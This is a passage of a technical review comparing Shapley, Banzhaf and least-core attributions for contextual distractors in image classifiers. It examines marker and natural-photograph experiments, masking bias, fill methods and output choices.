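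| Network | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core | Shapley gap | Banzhaf gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.179 | 0.035 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 | 0.639 | 0.576 |

For the transformer, the marker's mean credit has opposite signs under the Shapley value and the least core. For ResNet-50, it is positive under both, but about a fifth as large under the least core.

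The Banzhaf column helps explain the gap. The Banzhaf value and the sampled least core both depend mostly on half-visible pictures, while the Shapley value weights all context sizes equally. For ResNet-50, the marker's credit falls by 0.144 from Shapley to Banzhaf and by another 0.035 from Banzhaf to the least core. About four fifths of the gap therefore lies between two averages that differ only in how they weight context sizes. Nagarajan and colleagues also suggest context size as a partial reason for the small Banzhaf gap. For the transformer, only a tenth of the gap lies between Shapley and Banzhaf, so its result is much better evidence of a difference between averaging and constraints.

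The researchers give no standard errors for these means and do not report how many pictures they examined to find the 100. They also chose the pictures by a property closely related to the result. The least core has to cover the highest-scoring sampled coalitions. A region that lowers the logit in high-scoring contexts is often absent from those coalitions, which tends to reduce its credit. The sign-reversal test selects pictures in which the marker lowers the logit in such contexts. A gap in these pictures therefore shows that the effect can occur, but the gap may be smaller in other pictures.

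### Marker pictures without selection by sign

Kera and colleagues avoided this problem in a later version of the experiment. They used 100 correctly labelled cat pictures with a marker and did not select them by the sign of the marker's effect. The network was again a ResNet-50. They hid patches by painting them black and added up the credits of all the patches the marker touched.

The marker's mean total credit was +0.294 under the Shapley value and about −0.26 under the least core. The gap therefore does not depend on choosing pictures where the sign reverses.

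Kera and colleagues also measured the marker's effect on the full image. Adding the marker's patches lowered the cat logit in 74 of the 100 pictures, so the marker was a contextual distractor in those 74. The researchers report how often each rule gave the marker negative credit, both among all 100 pictures and among the 74. The remaining row of the table below comes from subtraction.

| Marker's effect on the complete picture | Pictures | Negative Shapley credit | Negative least-core credit |
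|---|---|---|---|
| lowers the cat logit | 74 | 28 | 57 |
| does not lower it | 26 | 3 | 10 |
| all pictures | 100 | 31 | 67 |

The Shapley value failed to give a contextual distractor negative credit in 46 of 74 pictures (62 per cent). This is the most direct measurement of the effect because it uses the full-image definition and requires no comparison with the least core.

The least core missed 17 of the 74 distractors. It also gave the marker negative credit in 10 of the 26 pictures where the marker did no harm, compared with 3 for the Shapley value. The sign of the credit matched the full-image effect in 73 pictures for the least core and 51 for the Shapley value, but always giving the marker negative credit would have matched in 74. The least core did give negative credit more often to harmful markers (77 per cent) than to the others (38 per cent). But part of its advantage over the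 Shapley value in this test comes from giving the marker lower credit whether or not it did harm.

The two versions of the experiment also give different results for ResNet-50. The least-core credit is slightly positive in the selected pictures and clearly negative in the unselected ones, although selecting for harm should have lowered the credit. The versions average over different patches, and the networks or the masking colours may also differ. Whichever difference is responsible, the sign of the least-core credit depends on details of the set-up.

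The same three researchers wrote both papers, so the later experiment is not an independent replication. Both experiments used a marker that the researchers had deliberately tied to the wrong class, so the 74 per cent rate in those pictures is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary photographs.

### Regions in natural photographs

The second experiment looks for distractors that nobody put there. It starts from Salient ImageNet, a collection that links features to ImageNet classes and provides masks showing where each feature appears in a photograph. Nagarajan and colleagues selected regions in five steps:

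1. They kept features that a majority of five annotators judged not to be part of the main object.
2. They converted each mask into patches of a 7 by 7 grid, counting a patch if the mask covered at least 20 per cent of it. They excluded masks that covered more than a quarter of the photograph.
3. They tested each region for sign reversal.
4. They located the feature again without using the mask. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, searched for the annotators' own words, and the segmentation model SAM refined the outline. The researchers kept a region only if the result agreed well enough with the original mask.
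5. They redrew the region from the area of agreement and repeated the sign-reversal test.

The measurement covered only photographs that the network labelled correctly, which left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. Both networks were standard versions trained on ImageNet.

For comparison, the researchers generated 200 control regions per network from other photographs. They placed boxes at random, matched in size to the selected regions, and used SAM to find a region for each box. To ensure that each control affected the logit noticeably, they required a mean absolute marginal contribution above 0.60 for ResNet-50 or 0.90 for the transformer. They also excluded regions that showed a sign reversal. The next table gives the mean total credit of each region's patches in logit units. The last column gives the share of regions that received more credit under Shapley values than under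 the least core.

| Network | Regions | Shapley | Least core | Gap | Higher Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | selected | 2.338 | 1.262 | 1.076 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | control | 0.614 | 0.838 | −0.224 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | selected | 2.177 | 1.645 | 0.532 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | control | 1.810 | 1.959 | −0.149 | 40.5% |

The Shapley value gives most selected regions more credit than the least core does, and gives most controls less. Weighting each patch by the fraction of it that the region covers makes little difference. The shares for the selected regions become 78.8 and 76.9 per cent, and the mean gaps keep their signs.

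The least core also assigns the selected regions positive credit on average for both networks, at 54 per cent of the Shapley credit for ResNet-50 and 76 per cent for the transformer. Over-credit in this experiment therefore means that a region's Shapley credit is larger than its least-core credit, not that its least-core credit is negative.

The two photographs that Nagarajan and colleagues show in detail follow the same pattern. In a photograph of a stove, the distractor is the fire, which has a Shapley credit of 3.60 and a least-core credit of 0.85. In one sampled context without the fire, the stove logit is 9.00, and adding the fire lowers it by 1.19. In the flagpole photograph, the flag has a Shapley credit of 3.76 and a least-core credit of 1.77. The least core puts relatively more credit on the stove's frame and on the pole, which the researchers regard as more stable evidence for the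 class.

Both rules give positive credit to the fire and the flag. The logit drops come from sampled contexts, not the complete photographs. The gaps of 2.75 and 1.99 are well above the average for either network, so the photographs illustrate the effect clearly but are not typical cases.

### Comparing the selected regions with the controls

The controls are important because a difference between two attribution rules is not surprising in itself. Shapley and least-core credits add up to the same total in each photograph, so the gaps between them add up to zero across the 49 patches, and a patch chosen at random has an expected gap of zero. The selected regions have gaps clearly above zero.

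Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between selected and control regions, which are 49 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 40 for the transformer. If the regions were independent, the four percentages would have standard errors of about 2 to 4 points. The true errors are probably larger, because several regions may show the same feature of the same class, but they are unlikely to be large enough to change this conclusion.

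The number of controls in the ResNet-50 comparison is slightly unclear. It cannot be 200, because no whole number of regions out of 200 gives 33.1 per cent. Nagarajan and colleagues say they excluded regions whose harm was large enough to change the predicted label, which could have reduced the number.

A more serious problem is that the two groups differ in several ways. The selected regions are recognisable things outside the main object, such as fires and flags, whereas a control can fall anywhere, including on the object. For ResNet-50, the controls also have much lower Shapley credit, 0.614 compared with 2.338, and a region with high Shapley credit can lose more credit under any other rule. Nagarajan and colleagues accept that the comparison describes these two groups and does not isolate the effect of sign reversal.

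A stronger comparison would match each selected region with a control that has about the same Shapley credit, in a photograph with a similar logit, and compare only their least-core credits. If the selected regions still had lower least-core credits, high Shapley credit alone could not explain the difference. The transformer's two groups are already fairly close, with mean Shapley credits of 2.177 and 1.810.

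### What the percentages count

The 82.5 per cent figure applies only to regions that passed the selection. Calculating the rate of over-credit among all candidate regions would also require the share that passed. If one candidate in a hundred passed, the over-credited regions found this way would make up less than 1 per cent of all candidates, and if half passed, about 41 per cent. Nagarajan and colleagues report how many regions remained but not how many they screened. They also state that their results describe the selected regions, not ImageNet photographs in general.

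The only hint about how often over-credit occurs is that the same search for features produced about three times as many regions for ResNet-50 as for the transformer. The rate of sign reversal may therefore depend strongly on the network, although the two networks also label different photographs correctly, which could account for some of the difference.

Selection affects the Shapley credits as well. When testing natural photographs for sign reversal, the researchers sampled every context size equally often, matching the Shapley weights for a region that counts as one player, and classed 70 per cent of the contexts as weak. Suppose a region adds 1 in every weak context and subtracts 1 in every strong one. Its Shapley credit as one player is then

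$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 1=0.4$$

This credit would be negative only if the mean loss in strong contexts were more than 7/3 times the mean gain in weak ones. Regions that pass the test are therefore likely to have positive Shapley credit simply because of where the researchers drew the line between weak and strong contexts.

The plain average of the same samples estimates the region's Shapley credit when the region is treated as one player, which is the quantity in the gap theorem. The reported credits are instead sums over patches. Reporting both would show how much of the gap depends on dividing the region into patches, without further runs of the classifier.

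Neither experiment estimates how often a region of an ordinary photograph is a contextual distractor. The studies with related examples don't estimate this either, because Zintgraf and colleagues show only individual photographs, and Adhikari and colleagues measure accuracy instead of logits.

Estimating the rate would take much less computation than computing credits. For a random sample of correctly labelled photographs, one could cover each of the 36 two-by-two blocks of a 7 by 7 grid in turn and record how often the correct logit rises. This takes 37 classifier runs per photograph, including one for the uncovered photograph. The result would depend on the block size, the masking colour and the smallest change counted, but it would at least be a proportion of a known number of cases.

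### Which pictures the least core uses

The gap theorem relies on the constraint for C, the complete image without the region. The random coalitions almost never include C in either the marker experiment or the natural photographs.

Even pictures that resemble C are rare. On a 7 by 7 grid, C has 44 patches if the region covers 5. A sampled coalition contains 24.5 patches on average, and only about one in 216,000 contains 40 or more. The sampled least core therefore contains almost no information about pictures in which nearly everything except the region is visible.

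The measured gaps therefore don't test the theorem. They could still reflect real harm, but in partly visible images rather than the complete image.

The difference in context sizes also complicates the comparison for natural photographs. Shapley credits cover nearly blank and nearly complete pictures, whereas least-core credits do not. In the marker experiment, the Banzhaf value shows that this difference matters a great deal for ResNet-50. Nagarajan and colleagues report no Banzhaf credits for the fires, flags and other natural regions. Computing them would help separate the effect of context size from the effect of replacing an average with constraints.

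Adding C as a constraint would be a more direct test. The marker experiment would need no extra classifier runs for this, because the researchers had already evaluated the full context without the marker when they selected the pictures.

Suppose the fire in the stove photograph lowered the complete picture's logit by 1.19, as it did in the sampled context. Such a constraint would then limit the fire's credit to ε − 1.19, where ε is the largest shortfall. The reported credit of 0.85 would exceed this limit unless ε were at least 2.04. If ε were smaller, the program would have to lower the fire's credit, allow a larger shortfall, or do both.

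A fair comparison would add one constraint for the complement of each region under study, including the controls. Adding C only for suspected distractors would put an extra upper limit on their credit but not on the controls', which could by itself widen the difference between the groups.

### Even shares

The other possible source of the natural-photograph result is the selector. Nagarajan and colleagues use the minimum-norm selector, which favours even shares, as the six-player game showed. This preference would lower the credit of regions that stand out and raise the credit of regions that have little, whether or not the selected regions do any harm. The reported means for selected regions and controls move in these directions.

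The ResNet-50 figures fit this explanation well. If every region's credit moved three quarters of the way from its Shapley value towards 0.91, the mean of the selected regions would fall from 2.338 to 1.27 and the mean of the controls would rise from 0.614 to 0.84. The reported least-core means are 1.262 and 0.838. The value 0.91 is also a plausible even share, since a region of 5 patches would receive 0.92 if 49 patches divided a logit of 9 equally. The agreement does not prove the explanation, because two free numbers, here the fraction moved and the target value, can always fit two means.

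The transformer's figures are harder to explain this way. Its selected regions have more Shapley credit than its controls (2.177 versus 1.810) but less least-core credit (1.645 versus 1.959). Moving all credits towards a common value can't reverse their order. Equal shares could produce the reversal only if the controls came from photographs with higher logits or covered more patches. So although the transformer has the smaller gap, its results are better evidence that the least core responds to something specific about the selected regions.

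The selector may also have had few allocations to choose from. When the program includes all coalitions, a few constraints can be enough to fix ε*, as those for the useful players and the harmful pair were in the six-player game, and many allocations then remain. With random coalitions on a grid of 64 patches, about 64 constraints together are usually needed to fix ε*, and that many also fix every patch's credit.

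Results from Kera and colleagues' marker pictures are consistent with this. The marker's mean credit was −0.259 with the solver's first answer, −0.250 with the minimum-norm selector and −0.257 with the entropic least core, and each method gave it negative credit in 67 per cent of the pictures. The minimum-norm mean covers only 97 pictures because three calculations failed, and all the entropic runs stopped at their iteration limit, though close to convergence. The choice of selector evidently made little difference for these pictures. Nagarajan and colleagues do not state how many coalitions they sampled for the natural photographs, and the selector would matter more with a very small sample.

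Reporting the range of least-core credit would show how much the selector contributes to the gap. Once ε* is found, solving two more linear programs for each photograph would give the region's minimum and maximum credit. If even the maximum were below the Shapley credit, there would be a gap whichever selector was used.

Even a narrow range would not make the credits reliable. If they are all calculated from the same few dozen random coalitions, another sample could give quite different credits. Repeating the calculation with new samples would show how much the credits vary. Kera and colleagues used a single sampling seed for the marker pictures, so the agreement between their three selectors does not measure this variation.

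### The comparison of largest shortfalls

Nagarajan and colleagues also compare explanation methods on 100 ordinary ImageNet test photographs, without looking for distractors. For each method, they calculate the largest shortfall among 4,096 sampled coalitions. The methods include Shapley values, the least core, and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which build heatmaps from the network's gradients and do not use coalitions. For comparison, they average each heatmap over the patches and rescale it so that the credits add up to the value of the whole image.

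| Method | Mean largest shortfall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.699 | 0.145 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.690 | 0.140 |
| Shapley value | 0.685 | 0.164 |
| Least core | 0.582 | 0.139 |

The least core has the lowest mean because it minimises this quantity by definition. It is also scored on the same coalitions used to compute it, since the researchers report the value that its solver reached. The other three methods were not fitted to the constraints from those coalitions. Scoring all four methods on new coalitions would remove this advantage.

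The difference is only about 0.10, less than one standard deviation, and the Shapley value does hardly better than gradient heatmaps, which ignore coalitions. But the table does not cover harmful regions. A method could keep its largest shortfall small and still give a distractor too much credit, as the least core did for 17 of the 74 harmful markers.

### Comparisons on other data

Li and colleagues, a separate research group, compared methods on tabular data instead of images. The minimum-norm least core beat the best of ten Beta-Shapley weightings on six of their 12 datasets (see the discussion of context weights).

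The least core won on four of the six datasets with fewer than 20 features, where the researchers could use every coalition. It won on only two of the six with more than 30 features, where they sampled 1,000 coalitions per feature for the least core but computed the semivalues exactly. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, and the datasets differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with Kera and colleagues' finding that sampling weakens the least core. The test measures how well each rule finds helpful features, so it can't show whether either rule over-credits harmful ones.

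Kera and colleagues also report mixed results on training data. In one test, they removed the training examples with the highest credit and retrained the model. A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. On artificial data, removing examples by their entropic least-core credit lowered average accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points more than removing them by Shapley credit. On the Dogfish dataset, the difference was at most 0.6 points.

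The Shapley value did better than the least core at finding harmful examples. Kera and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the labels in a training set of 489 emails and ranked the emails from lowest credit to highest. The Shapley ranking identified the mislabelled emails with an average precision of 0.456. The least core scored 0.268 with the minimum-norm selector and 0.274 in its entropic form, not far above the 0.211 of a random order. The researchers point out that a mislabelled email need not be a contextual distractor, because it doesn't generally switch between harmless and harmful as the context changes.

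## Whether masking produces part of the effect

All of these measurements use pictures with some patches covered by a plain colour. The classifiers learned from whole photographs, so a picture with 40 of its 49 patches blank is unlike anything in their training data. A region may raise the class logit in such a picture because of how the classifier responds to blank patches, not because the region is evidence for the class.

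Shapley values are sensitive to this problem because they give every context size the same total weight. On a 7 by 7 grid, about three quarters of the weight goes to contexts that leave more than a quarter of the picture blank. The masking explanation doesn't contradict the arithmetic of averaging, which holds for any value function, but it does raise doubt about whether v(S) measures evidence at all when S is small.

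### A penalty for blank patches

Suppose masking patches lowers the class logit by an amount that depends only on how many are masked. The Shapley axioms then divide this penalty equally among the patches. On a 7 by 7 grid, if the penalty is 9.8 when every patch is masked and zero when five or fewer are, each of the 49 patches receives a credit of 0.2 for removing the penalty.

If each patch in a five-patch region lowers the logit by 0.1 in every context, apart from the penalty, the region's full-image effect is −0.5, because covering five patches adds no penalty. Its Shapley credit is 5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = +0.5. The region is a contextual distractor with positive credit, but without the masking penalty its credit would be −0.5.

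Such a penalty doesn't necessarily create a gap between the two rules. If the other patches also have constant effects apart from the penalty, the least core contains the Shapley allocation. The penalty therefore can't easily explain why the selected regions in natural photographs had positive gaps and the controls had negative ones. To produce that pattern, blank patches would have to change how the classifier responds to particular content. For example, a flame on a plain background might look more like a lit burner to the classifier than the same flame in a complete kitchen.

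Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give an example in which the fill value interacts with another input. One term of their function is

$$-1.98\,x_6\,(x_4-0.94)$$

and both inputs equal 1. A missing x₆ counts as 0. The table shows two choices for a missing x₄.

| Value that replaces a missing x₄ | Effect of x₆ without x₄ | Effect of x₆ with x₄ | Shapley value of x₆ |
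|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.86 | −0.12 | +0.87 |
| 0.94 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.06 |

In both rows, x₆ lowers the output of the complete input by 0.12, so it corresponds to a contextual distractor. With a fill value of 0, its effect also reverses sign and it receives positive credit. Ren and colleagues regard 0.94 as the correct fill value because the whole term then vanishes when x₄ is missing. They concede that people usually can't determine the correct value for real images.

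### Ways to hide a patch

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that there is no agreed best method for erasing image information. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) describes methods ranging from replacing the erased region with a mean colour to inpainting, which fills it with plausible content.

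A fixed colour hides all the detail but adds edges and flat squares. "Mean colour" can refer to the average of the whole dataset or of the hidden segment. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight fills and found that colouring each segment with its own average hides less information than using one colour for all of them. The difference grew as the segments became smaller.

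Blurring a patch leaves its coarse shapes and colours in place. v(∅) is then the model's score for a fully blurred image instead of a blank one, and a patch's marginal contribution measures only the effect of restoring its fine detail. Part of a distractor's effect may therefore remain when the distractor is supposed to be absent.

With inpainting, v(S) also depends on how the inpainting program fills the hidden area. If it extends a cat's fur into that area, uncovering the real fur adds little to the logit. When S contains only a few patches, the program must generate most of the picture. Averaging the logit over many different fills makes v(S) an estimate of the expected logit given the visible patches, but this requires running the classifier many times for each coalition.

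Vision transformers can hide patches without any fill if one deletes the tokens of those patches and keeps the others with their original positions. Sumiyasu and colleagues use a related method, attention masking, which prevents the network from using the hidden tokens. Neither method works for a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, which needs a complete rectangle of pixels. A very short list of tokens may also be out of distribution for a transformer trained on complete images.

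### How much the choice changes

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how blank patches distort predictions by removing 16-by-16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When half of the squares were black, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new labels were largely irrelevant to the original one. Labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least salient squares first. A small vision transformer, with the removed squares' tokens deleted, kept its original label much longer.

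Masking with the dataset's mean colour gave results that closely matched those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred photographs. Jain and colleagues also tried squares of 28 and 32 pixels, the patch sizes of the 8 by 8 and 7 by 7 grids in the distractor experiments. The ResNet showed the bias at every size, though less with very large squares. Jain and colleagues used only random cropping and flipping as data augmentation when training these networks, so the bias may be larger or smaller in the ready-made networks that Nagarajan and colleagues used for natural photographs.

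Jain and colleagues then tested heatmaps from LIME, a method that masks random patches and fits a linear model to the resulting logits. They filled the masked patches with each of eight colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the heatmaps agreed barely more than random ones. LIME in this form doesn't compute Shapley values, but it relies on the same kind of masked image.

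Painting over patches affected the ResNet more than the transformer, but it affected the transformer more than deleting tokens did. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows that masking can still seriously bias a transformer's predictions. When black patches covered irrelevant parts of a brain scan, the predictions of a ViT-B/16 trained to find tumours shifted towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

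This shift also shows that the direction of the bias depends on the class. Blank patches lower the "tumour" score and raise the "healthy" score, so uncovering any patch tends to increase its credit for "tumour" and reduce its credit for "healthy".

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by multiplying the vector of logits by a matrix and adding a constant vector, both chosen so that masked pictures receive the label of the complete picture. A single constant vector would cancel out of every marginal contribution, so only the matrix would change the credits. But the bias grows with the share of blank patches, so they recommend a separate correction for each share, and those constants would not cancel. The classifier needs no retraining, so the method would be easy to try on contextual distractors. However, the correction is fitted to restore the original label even when the mask hides the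 tumour, so it may also remove some of the effect of losing real evidence.

Ren and colleagues compared ways of filling masked patches on 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They split the classifier's output into joint effects of sets of patches and masked some patches at random. To score each fill, they took the total size of the effects in the masked picture, subtracted the level found in white noise, and divided by the original total. A low score means masking removed most of the old effects and created few new ones.

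| Fill | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| zero (black) | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| samples that depend on the visible patches | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| values learned by Ren and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean is the best of the three simplest fills for digits and the worst for photographs. The learned fill values have the lowest scores, but Ren and colleagues designed them to reduce the effects that this score counts. The fill's effect on Shapley values also varied. On artificial functions with known answers, 83 per cent of the Shapley values were correct with a fill of zero and 73 per cent with the mean. On a decision tree for digits, about 93 per cent were correct with either fill.

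### Logit, margin or probability

A region that is a contextual distractor for one model output can be helpful for another. Suppose a photograph shows a cat in front of a scratching post, and the classifier has only the classes "cat" and "dog". The margin is the cat logit minus the dog logit.

| Visible regions | Cat logit | Dog logit | Margin | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
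| post | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| cat | 9 | 7 | 2 | 88.1% |
| cat and post | 8 | 4 | 4 | 98.2% |

In the full image, the post lowers the cat logit by 1 and the dog logit by 3, so the probability of "cat" rises by about 10 percentage points. The post is a distractor with positive credit when measured by the cat logit, because its full-image effect is −1 but its Shapley value is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. When measured by the margin, its effect is +2 and its Shapley value is 1.5, so the positive credit matches the sign of the effect.

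Logits have another weakness in nearly blank pictures. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A region could therefore raise all the logits by 2 just because the picture is no longer empty, and it would receive credit for every class without making any class more likely. The margin is a difference between logits, so this shared increase cancels out.

With more than two classes, the log-odds used by Ren and colleagues compare the explained class with all its rivals together:

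$$\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}=z_y-\log\sum_{k\ne y}e^{z_k}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the explained class and p_y is its probability. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the class probability itself, which changes very little when the classifier is already confident. With two classes, if a region lowers the margin from 6 to 5 in the complete picture, the probability falls by only 0.4 percentage points. If the same region raises the margin from 0 to 1 in a weak context, the probability rises by 23 points. Averaging probabilities can therefore hide a region's negative effect in the complete picture even more than averaging logits.

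The red marker's attribution could be quite different if it were computed on the margin. The marker is a cue for "dog", so it probably raises the dog logit in weak contexts too, perhaps by more than it raises the cat logit. Its effect on the margin could then be negative in every context, which would make any average of those effects negative too. The researchers could check this without rerunning the classifier if they saved all the logits.

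### What the distractor experiments left untested

Nagarajan and colleagues use the class logit and a fixed fill throughout, even for the transformer. They report no results with other masking methods, such as blurring, inpainting or deleting tokens, or with probabilities or margins in place of the logit. They mention the known criticism that Shapley values depend on the fill and present contextual distractors as an additional cause of misleading credit, but their experiments don't separate the two causes.

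The marker results give some evidence against the simplest masking explanation. Nearly all the sampled contexts in the sign-reversal test had about half of their patches blank, so the number of blank patches can't explain the difference between weak and strong contexts. However, blanking half of a picture is far more masking than Jain and colleagues needed to disrupt a ResNet-50. Context sizes varied much more for natural photographs, so the weak contexts there probably contain more blank patches than the strong ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of missing evidence from the effect of masking.

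Comparing the two networks doesn't show whether masking causes most of the gap either. If it did, we would expect the transformer to have a smaller gap, because it tolerates blank patches better. Its gap is smaller for natural photographs but larger in the marker experiment. Either difference could also be due to the networks' logits being on different scales.

Even the full-image effect depends on masking, because v(C) is the score of a picture with the region painted over. Jain and colleagues masked the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still found the same other objects. The ResNet changed its answers more with black paint than the transformer did with deleted tokens. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since people are informative about nearby objects.

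The marker's effect on the complete image can be measured without any masking. The researchers added the marker to existing cat pictures, so they could subtract the original picture's logit from the marked picture's logit. This would also check Kera and colleagues' count of 74 harmful markers, which relies on painting parts of the image black.

### A test with inpainting

A direct test would keep the networks, regions and contexts the same and replace the mean colour with several inpainted fills. If averaging explains the effect, the regions should still help in small contexts and do harm in the complete image.

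| Effect in small contexts | Effect in the complete picture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | the result supports the averaging explanation |
| zero or negative | negative | the harm is real, but the positive credit came from masking |
| positive, zero or negative | zero or positive | the apparent harm depended on the fill |

In the first case, the Shapley credit should also stay positive. If it became negative, averaging would still combine the region's helpful and harmful effects, but the credit would no longer have the wrong sign.

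An effect near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the distractor had no influence, because the inpainting program may have redrawn it. If a flag is masked, for example, the program might add a new one to the remaining pole and sky. Grounding DINO, the object detector used in the selection procedure, could check the inpainted images for the distractor.

How the regions were selected would also complicate the comparison. Some passed the sign-reversal test partly by chance, so repeating the test would probably show a weaker reversal with any fill. The fair comparison is between inpainting and a second measurement with the mean colour, both on new random contexts.

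Testing the transformer by deleting tokens would take fewer resources. ViT-B/16 turns each 16 by 16 pixel square into a token, so each patch of the 7 by 7 grid covers exactly four tokens. The marker experiment would need a different grid, because the patches of its 8 by 8 grid are 28 pixels wide and don't line up with the tokens.

The researchers could include pictures with blank patches in the training data for the ResNet in the marker experiment. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed, its labels became much more stable under masking. The drawback of retraining a ready-made network this way is that the attributions then explain a different network from the original. This matters less in the marker experiment, because the researchers trained that classifier themselves and want to know whether the effect occurs at all.

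Synthetic pictures could avoid fills. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides a collection of artificial birds whose parts can be removed individually. A similar collection could include a background object associated with the wrong class. With eight removable parts and objects, 256 pictures would cover every coalition, enough to compute the Shapley values and the least core exactly. If the training data also included incomplete birds, small coalitions would no longer be unfamiliar to the classifier.

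## Whether the credit is undeserved

Even if masking produced none of the effect, a contextual distractor's positive Shapley credit would still be a correct average. It takes a further argument to show that the credit is too high:

1. The region lowers the class score in the complete image.
2. An explanation of this prediction should reflect effects in the complete image.
3. The Shapley value gives the region positive credit, or more credit than another rule does.
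4. The Shapley value therefore gives the region too much credit.

Steps 1 and 3 can be checked by measurement. In the marker pictures of Kera and colleagues, the marker lowered the cat logit in 74 cases, and its Shapley credit was zero or positive in 46 of them. The evidence is weaker for natural photographs, because the selection procedure tested regions in sampled contexts rather than in the complete image. Step 3 also combines two claims. The fire in the stove photograph has positive credit under both rules, so the only possible objection to its Shapley credit is that it is larger than under the other rule. Step 2 is a claim about what an explanation is for, which no experiment can settle.

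### What the complete image requires

Nagarajan and colleagues argue for step 2 with the example of a cat picture. The classifier labels it correctly with or without a distractor, although the distractor lowers the cat logit. They write that the explanation should ideally reflect what the cat's own features contribute and not give the distractor excessive credit. This fits how people tend to read a heatmap. Someone who sees a strongly positive patch will expect the score to fall when the patch is covered, but covering a contextual distractor raises the score.

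The strictest version of step 2, which would make each region's credit equal to its full-image effect, is too strict because it gives zero credit to every patch of a zebra's coat when the other patches provide the same evidence. A milder version would only require the credit to have the same sign as the effect, but that can be impossible if the credits must also add up to the picture's score. Suppose a picture consists of two patches that each give a logit of 10 alone and give 8 together. Each patch has a full-image effect of 8 − 10 = −2, so both would need negative credit, yet the two credits must add up to 8. The Shapley value and the least core both give each patch 4.

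Positive credit for a harmful region is therefore not always an avoidable mistake. A weaker requirement, which can always be satisfied, is that the full-image effect should limit a region's credit without determining it. The least core sets such a limit, but the limit can be loose because ε* also depends on all the other coalitions.

The introduction to Nagarajan and colleagues' paper describes a different purpose for explanations, which is to find a small set of features that preserves the predicted label when everything else is masked. The complete image has no special role in that task. If a flame alone were enough for the label "stove", it would be a good answer, even if it lowered the stove logit of the complete image. Step 2 is much more convincing when someone asks which parts of a particular image raise or lower its score.

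Kera and colleagues give another reason to care about distractors, which they describe as players that help a little in most coalitions but do substantial harm in a few valuable ones. They consider this relevant to understanding failures in rare, high-impact situations. That is a reason to look for the worst case in any coalition, not only in the complete image.

### The case for the Shapley credit

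One can accept steps 1 and 3 and still reject the conclusion. The flag's Shapley credit of 3.76 correctly measures how much the flag adds on average in the flagpole photograph, which is a different quantity from its effect on the complete photograph.

The average may also help someone check the classifier for shortcuts. If a flag raises the flagpole logit when the pole is hidden, the classifier responds to flags, and it might give a high flagpole score to a flag draped over a balcony. The flag's full-image effect in a photograph with a clearly visible pole would not reveal this. Nagarajan and colleagues themselves suggest that a large gap between the two rules may indicate a shortcut, so a high Shapley credit is part of the signal they propose.

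In the marker experiment, positive credit could reflect a real regularity. If the dog, cat and bird classes are equally large, cats make up 23 per cent of the pictures with a marker and 41 per cent of those without one, so the marker is evidence against "cat" overall. But no bird picture has a marker, so the marker also rules out "bird", and the network might raise the cat logit for that reason when little else is visible. The positive contributions would then come from something the network learned correctly, even though the marker favours "dog" much more.

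This defence justifies interest in small contexts, but it is a weaker argument for averaging them with large ones. The Shapley value mixes the answers to two questions: how the classifier responds to flags without poles, and what the flag does in this photograph. A credit of 3.76 doesn't show which contexts it came from. One could answer the first question by averaging the flag's effect over small contexts only, or by collecting photographs of such flags. Two runs of the classifier are enough to answer the second.

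The weights in the mixture come from the axioms, not from the pictures the classifier will be used on. Every context size gets equal weight, whether or not photographs with 10, 50 and 90 per cent of their content hidden are equally common. The average is exact for the masked pictures, but it doesn't estimate how much the classifier will depend on flags in use.

### Disagreement with the least core

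A positive gap shows that the Shapley value and the least core assign different credit to a region. Li and colleagues explain why by interpreting each rule as an approximation of the game by a simpler one, in which a coalition's value is the sum of its players' credits. Semivalues, which include the Shapley value, minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over the coalitions, up to a constant added to every player's credit. The least core minimises the largest underestimate.

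A squared-error fit can leave one large error if it is accurate for most coalitions. In the six-player game, the four useful players alone are worth 100, but their Shapley credits add up to only 44. The least core raises this sum to 70 but gives the harmful pair −20, although the pair alone is worth 10. The pair's Shapley total of 6 is nearly right. Each rule describes one of these two coalitions badly, and neither error comes from a mistake in the calculation.

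Choosing the least core as the standard therefore means giving priority to the worst error rather than to the complete image. The complete image without the distractor is only one of the coalitions that the least core has to cover. Someone who accepts step 2 can show over-credit by comparing the Shapley credit directly with the full-image effect, without using the least core. By that comparison, the least core also gave too much credit to at least 17 of the 74 harmful markers.

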